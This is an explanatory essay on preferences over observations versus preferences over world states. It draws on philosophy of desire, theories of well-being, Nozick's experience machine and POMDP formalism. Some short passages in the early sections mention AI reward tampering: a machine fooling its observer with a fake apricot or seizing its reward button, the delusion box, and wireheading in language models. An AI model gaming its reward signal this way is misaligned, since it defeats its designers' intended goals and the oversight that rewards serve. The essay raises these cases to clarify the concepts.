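# Preferences over observations and preferences over external world states

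## Experiences, observations, beliefs and states of the world

A preference over observations is a preference about what an agent sees, hears, reads or otherwise takes in. A preference over external world states is a preference about how things are outside the agent, whether or not the agent ever finds out. The distinction comes up in philosophical theories of desire and well-being, and in computer science when people specify a goal for a machine that gets information about its surroundings only through cameras and other inputs. The two kinds of preference usually lead to the same actions, so people easily mistake one for the other.

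Suppose Daniel's sister is in hospital with pneumonia in another city, and he wants her to recover. On Thursday the ward texts him that she is well and going home. Normally, the ward would have sent the message because she recovered, Daniel would believe it because he read it, and he would feel relieved because he believed it. Any of these steps can fail. The ward may have texted the wrong family, or she may have recovered while his phone was dead. Her recovery and his belief that she has recovered can each occur without the other, so there are four possible cases.

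| | Daniel believes she has recovered | Daniel does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| She has recovered | Desire satisfied, and he is glad | Desire satisfied, and he goes on worrying |
| She has not recovered | Desire not satisfied, though he is glad | Desire not satisfied, and he goes on worrying |

The entries follow what philosophers call the standard view, on which only the row matters. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, describes a desire as a relation between a person and a proposition, where the desire that p is satisfied if p is true and frustrated otherwise. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the view against two common objections and describes it as purely semantic. Satisfaction depends on whether the content of the desire matches the facts, much as the truth of a belief does, and nothing needs to happen in the person's mind.

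Shaw distinguishes this sense of "satisfaction" from another, in which a desire is satisfied when it ends in its normal way. Hunger ends that way with a meal, but not with a pill that erases the appetite. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, and so have what he desires, while the desire continues. People also call themselves satisfied when they feel content. In this report, "satisfaction" means that the desired state of affairs obtains, and "felt satisfaction" means the contentment, or the belief that one has got what one wanted. Whether Daniel is any better off for a recovery he never hears about is a separate question, and theories of well-being give different answers.

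### Four things a preference can be about

The table's two columns are too coarse for most purposes, because "how things look to Daniel" covers three different things: his experience (the feeling of relief), his observation (the input that reaches him, here certain words on a screen), and his belief, held to some degree, that she has recovered. All three differ from the world state, which includes the condition of her lungs and everything else that is true, whether or not he knows it. In a broad sense Daniel's feelings and beliefs are also facts about the world, so we add the word "external" to mark the contrast with them.

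Experiences, observations, beliefs and states of the world can each occur without any of the others. Daniel might read the good news after two nights without sleep and feel nothing, in which case he has the observation without the experience. A sedative might give him the experience without the belief, by calming him while he still thinks his sister is gravely ill. If the ward texted the wrong family, he would feel relieved even though his sister still has pneumonia.

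Observations and beliefs can also differ. Daniel may read the message and distrust it, because this ward has mixed up its patients before. Or he may conclude, without any message, that she must be well by now after three weeks of antibiotics. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2011) gives a similar example. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. Since he cannot hear them, he believes they are resting and so counts them as reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness, and he judges it from a mental model built from earlier observations.

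*Environmental goals*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, illustrates the gap between observation and world state with a machine whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. A human observer presses a button on seeing the apricot, and the machine receives the button's signal. As long as the signal and the apricot occur together, learning to get the signal is the same as learning to put apricots on plates. This stops being true if the machine can fool the observer with a cheap fake apricot or gain control of the button.

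Beliefs about the world state can also be wrong or missing. The essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a person who wants someone who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, but who may never find out whether they are. It also describes how its author values the happiness of people he will never meet or even think about. This preference concerns how those people are, even though he has no belief about any one of them in particular.

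### Actions, histories and hidden states

Formal work on agents divides time into steps. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation, and the world changes. The symbols below are the usual ones, but some authors use others. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes z for the state and x for the observation.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|---|
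| a | action | what the agent does at a time step | he phones the ward |
| o | observation | the input it receives at a time step | the nurse's answer |
| h | history | all its actions and observations so far | every call and message to date |
| s | world state | how things are, including what it never observes | her lungs, among much else |
| b | belief state | its summary of which world state it may be in, usually a probability distribution | 0.6 that she is well, 0.4 that she is not |
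| r | reward | a number for a single time step | a point for each day she is well |
| u | utility function | a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better | 1 if she recovers, 0 if not |

A history is h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where the subscripts mark time steps. It does not include the world state. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models (2026)* starts from this model and describes the state as latent. A latent variable is any quantity in a model that the agent infers and never directly observes. Everyday objects such as trees and cars are latent variables for a person, whose eyes receive only light. *The Pointers Problem* points out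 that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

An agent turns observations into a belief state by updating probabilities. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with four squares in a row, of which the third from the left is the goal. The other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three, each equally likely. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, and it stays put if a wall blocks the move. If it tries east once and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries east again and still does not see the goal, they become roughly 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The two observations were the same, but the belief changed because the agent also took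 account of its actions and the layout of the squares.

An agent that computes its belief state properly can discard the history itself, which would add no information about the present state. But Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the belief state holds no more information than the history it summarises. If Daniel's calls and messages contain no evidence about whether his sister has recovered, reasoning about them will not settle the question.

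### Reward and utility

Some authors in this literature use "reward" for a score attached to the world, and others use it for part of the agent's input. Kaelbling and colleagues write R(s, a), a score for taking action a in state s, and the observations in their model need not include that score. In Hibbard's account of a reinforcement-learning agent, by contrast, the reward arrives as part of the observation. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish an implemented reward, computed from observations alone, from an intended reward that depends on the true latent state. For Daniel, the implemented reward might be a point for each cheerful message, and the intended reward a point for each day his sister is well. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes a position between these, in which the agent treats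 the reward it receives as evidence about an unknown utility function over states. A chess program of this kind would use its reward to learn which board positions are good.

A utility function ranks outcomes and measures how much better one is than another. Levine restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result on when such a function exists. The result assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities change slightly, and keeps the same preference when both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Under these assumptions, there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and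 unit.

The theorem does not restrict what the outcomes are. A perfectly consistent agent could have preferences over observations, histories or world states. An observation-based utility function, u(o), takes only the agent's observations as input. A history-based one, u(h), also takes the agent's actions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence (2025)* uses history-based utility functions, which include the sum of rewards as a special case. A state-based utility function, u(s), takes the world state as input.

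### Choosing by an estimate and wanting the estimate

Daniel has no direct access to his sister's lungs, so even if all he cares about is her recovery, he has to act on his beliefs. An agent with a state-based utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | h, a) · u(s)

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of the possible states s, each multiplied by the probability that s comes about given the history and the action. If u is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that she recovers. The probabilities come from Daniel's beliefs, but u is a function of the state.

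Daniel always does what he believes will make his sister's recovery most probable, but it doesn't follow that his goal is to have a high estimate of her chances. Suppose she has a 0.6 chance of recovery if he does nothing, and the ward will report the outcome truthfully. He can pay for a specialist, which raises her chance to 0.8, get a friend on the ward to send good news whatever happens, or take an imaginary drug that will leave him certain she is well.

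| Option | Chance that she recovers | Chance of a good message | His later degree of belief, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the specialist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Have a friend send good news | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Take the drug | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If Daniel wants his sister to recover, he pays for the specialist. If he wanted only to receive a good message, he would call the friend, but he would remember the arrangement, so the message would leave his belief in her recovery at 0.6. The drug is the best choice only if he wants the belief itself. If he wants her to recover, he judges the drug by the estimate he has before taking it, which puts her chances at 0.6. The certainty he would have afterwards doesn't make the drug a better choice, because he uses his estimate to predict whether she will recover and doesn't value the estimate itself.

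In the specialist's row, all three numbers match. If nobody could rig messages or take such drugs, the numbers would match for every option, and the three preferences would always lead to the same choice. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, is a formal construction similar to the friend's trick.

Kaelbling and colleagues meet the same puzzle when they solve a POMDP by converting it into a problem about belief states. They define the reward for a belief as ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the average of the state rewards weighted by the agent's probabilities. They concede that the agent can seem to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states." They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the average is the reward it can expect.

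That answer depends on the model being correct. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone has failed according to a utility function over world states, however high its estimate was, but it has fully succeeded according to a utility function over its own beliefs.

Some formal models reward beliefs for their own sake. In *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees (2023)*, the reward is the sum of an expected reward for the state and a reward for the belief itself, such as one for low uncertainty. The belief reward can produce preferences that no utility function over the external state could. Suppose Daniel can do nothing more for his sister and just wants to know whether she has recovered, so he would rather be certain of either outcome than stay at fifty-fifty. Whatever utilities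 are assigned to "recovered" and "not recovered", the fifty-fifty belief gets their average, which can't be lower than both. His preference must therefore be about his belief. But some preferences about beliefs also fit this averaging form. Wanting to be as sure as possible that she has recovered is one, and it takes an option like the drug to distinguish it from wanting her to recover.

Curiosity also doesn't show whether an agent has preferences over observations or over world states. An agent that cares only about world states will often use time or resources to get information, because information improves its later choices. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot lost in an office building that stops to read the signs on the wall. Levine contrasts such an agent with the "active predictor" of theoretical neuroscience, a model in which information is valuable in itself as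 well as a means to other ends.

Refusing information is stronger evidence that people care about more than external states. If getting the information takes no money or effort, might help and affects no one else's behaviour, an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about external states has no reason to turn it down. *Information Avoidance*, by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, reviews research finding that people do turn it down. One explanation it discusses is that information enters people's utility directly. A man who leaves a letter from the hospital unopened may be protecting his beliefs, or the feelings that come with them. He may still care far more about his health than about what the letter would make him believe.

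## When a desire is satisfied, and whether the person must know it

The argument for the standard view of satisfaction has three premises:

1. Every desire has a content, p, which a that-clause can state.
2. A desire that p is satisfied if and only if p is true.
3. p can be true while it seems false to the person, and false while it seems true.

If these are right, satisfaction can't consist in the belief, or the feeling, that one has got what one wanted.

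People often say what they want by naming a thing rather than a state of affairs, as in "I want a drink". Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, treats this as shorthand. The speaker may want to quench his thirst or to pour the drink over someone's head, and p differs between the two cases. Even a that-clause can leave out part of p. For example, Mary may want her friends' quarrel to end without wanting it to end because she has shot them. So p is often more specific than the words people use for it. This leaves open what gives a desire one content rather than another.

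A remark about orders in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* supports the second premise. Someone is told to bring a yellow flower, and he defends his choice by saying that, after he heard the order, this flower gave him a feeling of satisfaction. But nobody asked him for a flower that would give him that feeling. He carried out the order if he brought a yellow flower, and satisfying a desire is like carrying out an order in this respect.

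The third premise has exceptions. Suppose a man stranded in the snow wants to feel warm. He might feel warm without paying attention to it, but he could hardly feel warm while it seemed to him that he felt cold. His desire is for an experience, so having the experience satisfies it. Whisky would give him what he wants, because it makes people feel warmer even as their bodies lose heat. If he wanted to *be* warm, the whisky would only make him think he was.

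Whether a desire for knowledge is satisfied depends on both the mind and the world, since nobody can know something false. The table compares four desires Daniel might have, assuming he feels relieved whenever he believes his sister is well.

| What Daniel wants | She is well and the ward tells him | She is well but his phone is dead | She is ill but he gets another family's message |
|---|---|---|---|
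| That she recover | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| To know that she has recovered | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| To believe that she has recovered | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| To feel relieved | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

In the last column, Daniel thinks he knows that she is well, so his desire to know seems to him to be satisfied when it isn't. All four desires obey the second premise, because each is satisfied exactly when its own content is true. The exceptions limit the conclusion to cases where p doesn't itself include belief or feeling. In those cases, a desire can be satisfied without either.

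### Russell's restlessness and Wittgenstein's punch

Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), rejected the idea that a desire begins with a thought of the thing desired. He started with animals. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs about and goes to places where it has often found food. Once it has eaten, it may lie down and sleep. Russell called such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle. The cycle tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. Its "purpose" is the result that ends it, normally in a period of quiet. The animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

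Russell thought the same definitions fitted people. Discomfort starts the cycle, so desire is "a push, not a pull". A conscious desire adds a true belief about what will end the discomfort. Because only experience can show what will end it, people are often wrong about what they want. In one example, a man whose lover has hurt his vanity feels restless and decides he wants to travel round the world. He finds the East disappointing until he hears that she has been jilted in turn, and then the tropical islands delight him.

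Daniel's case is a problem for this account. He paces and keeps phoning the ward. If his sister recovers while his phone is dead, he goes on pacing, but he stops if he gets the message meant for another family. Her recovery can end his restlessness only through something that reaches him, so on a literal reading of Russell's definition, Daniel wants good news. Russell could reply that some of Daniel's behaviour, such as paying for a specialist, tends to cause a recovery and not just a message, but the message would end that behaviour too.

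Russell did distinguish desires for facts from desires for beliefs. He thought that people who want everyone to admire them can get much of the satisfaction from believing that everyone does, but that some of the original discomfort would remain. That may be true of a vain man who half suspects the truth. Daniel has been misled and suspects nothing, so he has no remaining discomfort to show that he wanted the fact rather than just the belief.

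Baumann quotes Wittgenstein's objection that if a punch in the stomach took away a man's appetite for an apple, then on Russell's account the punch would be what he had wanted all along. The *Philosophical Investigations* makes the general point that an event can stop a wish without fulfilling it, and adds that a person might get what he wished for and still not feel satisfied. To say "I should like an apple" is not to predict that an apple will remove an unpleasant feeling.

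Baumann thinks a Russellian can deal with the punch by requiring that the discomfort end in pleasure or relief, and that this result from behaviour the discomfort caused. The punch brings no relief of that kind. Nor does a drug that someone slips into a man's coffee to cheer him up, since the man did nothing to get it. However, the repaired account still gives the wrong answer about Daniel. Suppose his worry led him to ask the ward for a text, and he got the wrong one. His discomfort caused the request that led to the message, and the message relieved him, so the account counts his desire as satisfied even though his sister is still ill.

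Baumann accepts a deeper objection, that a desire is connected to its content by logic and not by what happens to end it. Wanting candidate A to win an election differs from wanting candidate B to lose, though the pleasure afterwards may be the same. Some desires, such as a wish to travel to Paris from far away within ten minutes and at little cost, lead to no behaviour. When Annie wants a ham sandwich and believes the shop next door sells them, she has a reason to go there, which is hard to explain if her desire is only a discomfort that various things might remove.

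Baumann keeps from Russell a link between two beliefs. He concludes that a rational person who believes she wants something also believes that getting it would be satisfying, because "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" sounds close to a contradiction. This is plausible for apples but less so for a woman who wants her grandchildren to prosper after her death and expects to feel nothing by then. Baumann's claim holds in her case only if "satisfying" can mean "worth choosing", which involves no feeling.

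### What people in fact want

None of this proves that Daniel wants his sister to recover, because the satisfaction argument explains when a desire that p is satisfied, not which p anyone desires. Psychological hedonists, who think people ultimately want only pleasant experiences for themselves, can accept the second premise and add that the content of every basic desire is an experience. Daniel's own testimony doesn't settle what he wants either. Russell thought that people who punish wrongdoers often believe they want to reform them when they really want to hurt them.

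Desires about things a person expects never to find out are better evidence. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a woman on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and his desire won't last. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed, even after his death, which he believes will be the end of him.

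A hedonist could answer that the thought of Venice surviving is pleasant now. That would explain why someone gives money to protect the city, if giving helps him believe it is safe. But then any cheaper way of keeping that belief should suit him equally well. If he would refuse a pill that made him certain of Venice's safety and no longer interested in paying for its sea defences, his desire is probably about Venice. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they liked, presents the same kind of choice on a much larger scale.

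### Whether satisfaction makes a person better off

Theories of well-being disagree about whether Daniel is better off if his sister recovers and he never hears of it. In an appendix on what makes someone's life go best, Parfit sorts these theories into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for a person is whatever makes his life happiest. On objective list theories, things such as knowledge or being a good parent are good for people whether or not they want them. On desire-satisfaction theories, which Parfit calls desire-fulfilment theories, a person's good depends on getting what he wants.

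Desire-satisfaction theories appeal partly because they let people's own concerns count. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, points out that people value friendship, truth, privacy and achievement as well as pleasure. If someone has the things she wants and thinks her life is going well, it seems arrogant to insist that her life is not going well because it contains too little enjoyment. On the simplest version, a person is better off each time she desires that p and p is the case, even if she feels no satisfaction. Almost everyone restricts this to intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Someone who wants to turn on a CD player only in order to hear a band gains nothing if the machine turns on but no music comes out.

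Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Parfit calls the simple theory the Unrestricted Theory. Together with the satisfaction argument, it implies that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds that implausible and rejects the theory. Philosophers usually call this case the stranger on the train, although the train comes from his other example, about a woman who has no disease.

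Heathwood quotes two similar objections. Shelly Kagan imagines someone who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the theory implies that he is better off, which Kagan calls absurd. James Griffin complains that people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of the things they desire have nothing to do with their well-being.

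Three things might explain why the stranger's cure seems not to benefit Parfit: it isn't part of his life, he never learns of it, and he no longer has the desire when it happens. Each suggests a different repair to the theory. Heathwood quotes a version of the case that leaves out the forgetting, and the cure still doesn't seem to make Parfit's life better. The lapse of the desire therefore can't be the whole explanation, which leaves the other two.

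### Desires about one's own life

To avoid this problem, Parfit restricts the theory to desires about one's own life and calls the result the Success Theory. It excludes the stranger's cure and the number of atoms, but still counts some facts that the person never discovers. If a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, it is bad for him if they do, even if he never suspects it.

The Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life, but it is hard to say which desires these are. Parfit imagines being an exile who can't communicate with his children. He might claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which would make almost anything that happens to them count under the theory. Parfit answers by distinguishing real changes in a thing from changes in what people can truly say about it. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that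 Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Likewise, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children and the exile doesn't know, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory.

An exiled father will never hear how his children's lives turn out. One child can't find work because of the education his father chose, and another becomes a petty thief. If their lives go wrong because of how he raised them, the Success Theory counts this as bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and failed. The theory gives weight to distant events when they determine whether a person succeeded at something he was trying to do.

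This handles the clear cases, but its verdict on Daniel's desire that his sister recover is harder to accept. That desire is about her life, so if he has done nothing to help her, her recovery doesn't benefit him on the Success Theory, even when he learns of it from the ward. His relief might benefit him if he also wants to be free of worry, but the recovery itself would not. If he has paid for the specialist, his success in helping her does count. Many people would think her recovery is good for him in both cases. Heathwood objects more generally that many desires that aren't about a person's own life matter to how well that life goes. He thinks the restriction is a mistake even if someone can define it clearly.

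The restriction also still counts some desires about one's own life that seem worthless to satisfy. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. Every morning she wakes with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. A theory that adds up satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, implies that the addiction improves her life. Parfit therefore prefers versions that count only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about large parts of it. When she considers her life in this way, she would prefer not to be an addict.

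### Satisfaction after death

If people can benefit from events that they never learn about, perhaps they can benefit from events after they die. Parfit supposes that he works for fifty years to save Venice and that a flood destroys it after his death. On the Success Theory, his life went less well than people had believed, because his work was in vain. This requires only that how well a life went can depend on later facts, not that the flood changes the past.

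Parfit compares the dead with the exile, whose failure as a parent is bad for him although he never knows of it. If his ignorance makes no difference, it's hard to see why his death should, since death only makes it certain that he will never find out.

Death also ends the exile's desire. Some theorists hold that getting something benefits a person only if he wants it at the time, and they have a reason unrelated to death. Heathwood describes someone who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but whose taste changes to easy listening a week before. Playing him rock and roll wouldn't benefit him, however long he had wanted it.

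Parfit could reply that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if he still wants to swim then. A wish for party music is probably like this. The wish that Venice survive is not, since someone who expects death to be the end of him can't make such a wish depend on his still having it.

But Parfit also describes a case that points the other way. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. Most people would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. If an unconditional desire can lose its force during life, it isn't obvious why it should keep that force after death. Parfit considers both the claim that the flood would be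 bad for him and its denial defensible.

### The experience requirement

Parfit suspects that people who deny that the flood could be bad for him are assuming that nothing can be bad for a person unless it affects their experience. This assumption, applied to benefits as well as harms, is called the experience requirement. Philosophers often use the same name for a stronger claim, that two people whose experiences feel exactly the same must be equally well off.

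The two versions differ over deception. Suppose two women have marriages that feel exactly alike to them, but one husband is perfectly concealing an affair. His pretended affection influences his wife's experience, so the weaker version allows that it might harm her. The stronger version rules out any difference between the two women's well-being. L. W. Sumner's theory of welfare accepts only the weaker requirement. In his theory, a person has to experience her life as going well, but her happiness may not count in full if it rests on false information.

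The stranger and the atoms provide some support for a requirement of this kind, since it would explain why neither matters to the person's welfare. But neither Griffin's objection nor Kagan's implies such a requirement. In the passage Heathwood quotes, Griffin accepts that cheating a person out of an inheritance he never expected and never hears about can harm him. Griffin's complaint is about things that don't affect a person's life in any way, and Kagan's is that the number of atoms has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's life. Both objections would still apply if the person found out that his desire was satisfied. Telling the lover of primes that the number is prime might please him, but the number itself would remain irrelevant to his welfare.

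The main argument against the requirement uses pairs of lives like the two marriages. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, asks readers to compare the welfare of people whose experiences are identical, instead of asking whether they would enter Nozick's machine, because someone might refuse to enter for reasons other than his own good, such as a duty to his family. Lin thinks such comparisons give some reason to reject hedonism but don't refute it. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, cautions that Nozick's example has more complicated implications than people tend to realise.

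In later work, Lin concludes that none of the existing positive arguments for the requirement succeed. The most promising one he finds starts from the fact that only beings with experiences seem to have welfare; nothing is good or bad for a stone, for example. This would be unsurprising if well-being depended entirely on experience.

A desire-satisfaction theorist can also explain why only beings with experiences have a welfare. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only genuine attraction as relevant to well-being. If only beings with experiences can be attracted to things, then only they can have a welfare, though what attracts them may be something they never experience. The restriction doesn't by itself exclude Parfit's desire for the stranger to be cured,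 since his sympathy seems genuine.

### Believing that one has what one wants

In his own 2006 response to the stranger case, Heathwood first proposes to count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Parfit is unaware of the cure, so it doesn't benefit him. Daniel does benefit when he hears that his sister has recovered, although her recovery isn't an event in his own life.

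When Heathwood states the theory in full, however, he requires only belief. In *subjective desire satisfaction*, a person has an intrinsic desire for p at some time and believes at that time that p obtains. This is good for her to the degree that the desire is intense. If she believes that p does not obtain, it is bad for her to the same degree. The welfare in a life is the sum:

W = Σ i · b

Here i is the intensity of a desire, and b is 1 if the person believes that she has what she desires, −1 if she believes that she doesn't, and 0 if she believes neither. The sum covers every such desire in the person's life. The formula doesn't depend on whether p is true, so two people with the same desires and beliefs are equally well off on this theory, however different their circumstances are.

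Daniel's choice shows this effect. The specialist raises his sister's chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.8, while the imaginary drug would leave him certain she is well. We can give his desire an intensity of 10, assume he will learn the outcome unless he takes the drug, and ignore his other desires. On Heathwood's theory, the specialist gives Daniel an expected welfare of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while the drug gives him 10. If welfare depended on whether she actually recovered, the specialist would still give him 6, but the drug would give him 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. So the two theories disagree about which option is better *for Daniel*.

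They needn't disagree about what Daniel wants or what he should do. Heathwood keeps the standard account of when a desire is satisfied, and he doesn't claim that Daniel's desire is for a belief. Daniel can accept that the drug would be better for him and still pay for the specialist, because he cares more about his sister than about his own welfare.

External facts still matter on this theory because they cause beliefs. The best way to make someone believe he is hearing easy listening at his party is usually to play it. If he spent most of his life expecting rock and roll, those years of pleasant anticipation were good for him even though he never got it.

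The stranger case supports requiring that the person be aware that the desire is satisfied, but it gives no reason to drop the requirement that p be true. To justify dropping it, Heathwood argues that pleasure is subjective desire satisfaction, so the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are the same. Anyone who thinks the deceived wife is worse off than the other will take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

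The account of pleasure is also open to question. A man may want to hear a song he loved at twenty, believe that he is hearing it, and be bored. Heathwood could answer that a bored man wants to be doing something else, but that wouldn't explain why he gets no pleasure from the song, which he also wants to hear. In *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, Feldman argues against a related theory by Wayne Davis, on which being happy is believing that the things one wants to be true are true. Feldman instead bases happiness on taking pleasure in things, which he distinguishes from wanting them and believing one has them.

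*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) returns to the requirement that Heathwood first proposed. It argues that a person benefits from a desire that p only if the desire is actually satisfied and she is aware at the time both that p and that she desires p. Merely believing that the desire is satisfied is not enough. Awareness here is factive, so nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. The stranger's cure doesn't benefit Parfit, who is unaware of it, and the drug doesn't benefit Daniel if his sister is still ill.

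This makes benefit resemble the satisfaction of a desire to know. Daniel benefits only when his sister is well and he knows it. Harm is harder to account for. If a frustrated desire is bad for someone only when she knows it is frustrated, then a perfectly concealed affair doesn't harm the deceived wife. It only deprives her of the benefit of a faithful marriage. Parfit thought that such deception was positively bad for the person deceived. A defender of the theory who agrees with him would need a weaker condition for harm than for benefit, and would have to explain why an undiscovered betrayal can make a life worse when an undiscovered cure can't make one better.

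## The experience machine and what people choose

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. The person floats in a tank with electrodes attached, while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Daniel could program the machine to give him the experience of his sister getting well and visiting him every Sunday.

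Nozick's stipulations rule out several ordinary reasons for refusing. Users choose from a large library of experiences, so they don't need much imagination. Every two years they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years, and while inside they don't know they are in the machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick also asks readers to ignore who services the machines and any distress just before plugging in. In a 1989 version, he made the choice last for life and added a random device so that life in the machine could include surprises. He also explained that the alternative to plugging in is not a life of torture.

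Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. They want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would make a person brave or kind before she plugged in, and a result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. Nozick found these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them. But if all Daniel wants is for his sister to recover, a result machine that cured her would give him that. So some of Nozick's reasons concern a person's own part in events, which a preference about the external world need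 not include.

### Two arguments

Philosophers have drawn two conclusions from the refusal, one about what people want and the other about what is good for them. The preference argument is:

1. If a person cared only about her own experiences, she would choose the machine, because it offers better ones.
2. Some people understand the offer and still choose real life.
3. So these people care about something besides their own experiences.

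The welfare argument starts from the same refusals:

1. Some people who understand the offer choose real life for their own sake, and not out of duty or concern for others.
2. The best explanation is that contact with reality is itself good for a person.
3. So experience is not the only thing that is good for a person.

The second premise of the welfare argument connects what people want with what is good for them, and the preference argument doesn't need it. Lorenzo Buscicchi points out in *The Experience Machine*, an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, that a purely deductive version of the welfare argument would be invalid. Most people value wealth, for instance, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which leaves it open to rival explanations.

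Someone who holds Heathwood's theory of subjective desire satisfaction could accept the first argument and reject the second. On that theory, a person is well off if she believes she has what she wants, so a woman in the machine may be doing extremely well even though she would have refused to enter it. Anyone who accepts the stronger experience requirement can also say she wanted something that would have done her no good.

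The standard desire-satisfaction theory would provide the missing connection, since it says that getting what one wants is good for one. But it also implies that people who want to plug in would be better off in the machine. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) therefore questions the conventional view that the machine is a problem for hedonism but not for desire theories. Nozick didn't rely on a desire theory. He wrote in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

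In the same work, Nozick gives an example that supports the preference argument without a machine. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics only pretend to admire it, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Nozick says the man doesn't merely want to take pleasure in these things: "he wants them to be so." His pleasure depends on believing that they are so. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* makes a similar point about parents. A device could simulate the feeling of having healthy children, but parents want their children to actually be healthy.

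### Asking people who are already in the machine

Nozick didn't survey anyone, but Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students. Of these, 66 (84%) chose reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario's stipulations, such as the worry that the machine might not work properly.

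These answers don't all weaken the two arguments equally. A student who fears a breakdown may care only about her experiences and expect bad ones. Another student wrote that he had responsibilities to others. His answer doesn't support the welfare argument, which concerns his own good, but it does support the preference argument. He would feel no guilt in the machine, so if he stays out for other people's sake, he cares about more than how his life will feel.

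If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should want to leave it when they learn that they are already inside. Felipe De Brigard tested this on undergraduates in 2010. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), the student learns that someone connected her by mistake. She can go back to her real life, or stay and have her memory of the conversation removed. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to return, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

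De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates this bias with an experiment that rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, assigned at random, and then let them swap. Only about 10% did, though about half should have wanted to if their preferences had not depended on what they already had. The bias favours real life in Nozick's scenario and the machine in De Brigard's. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

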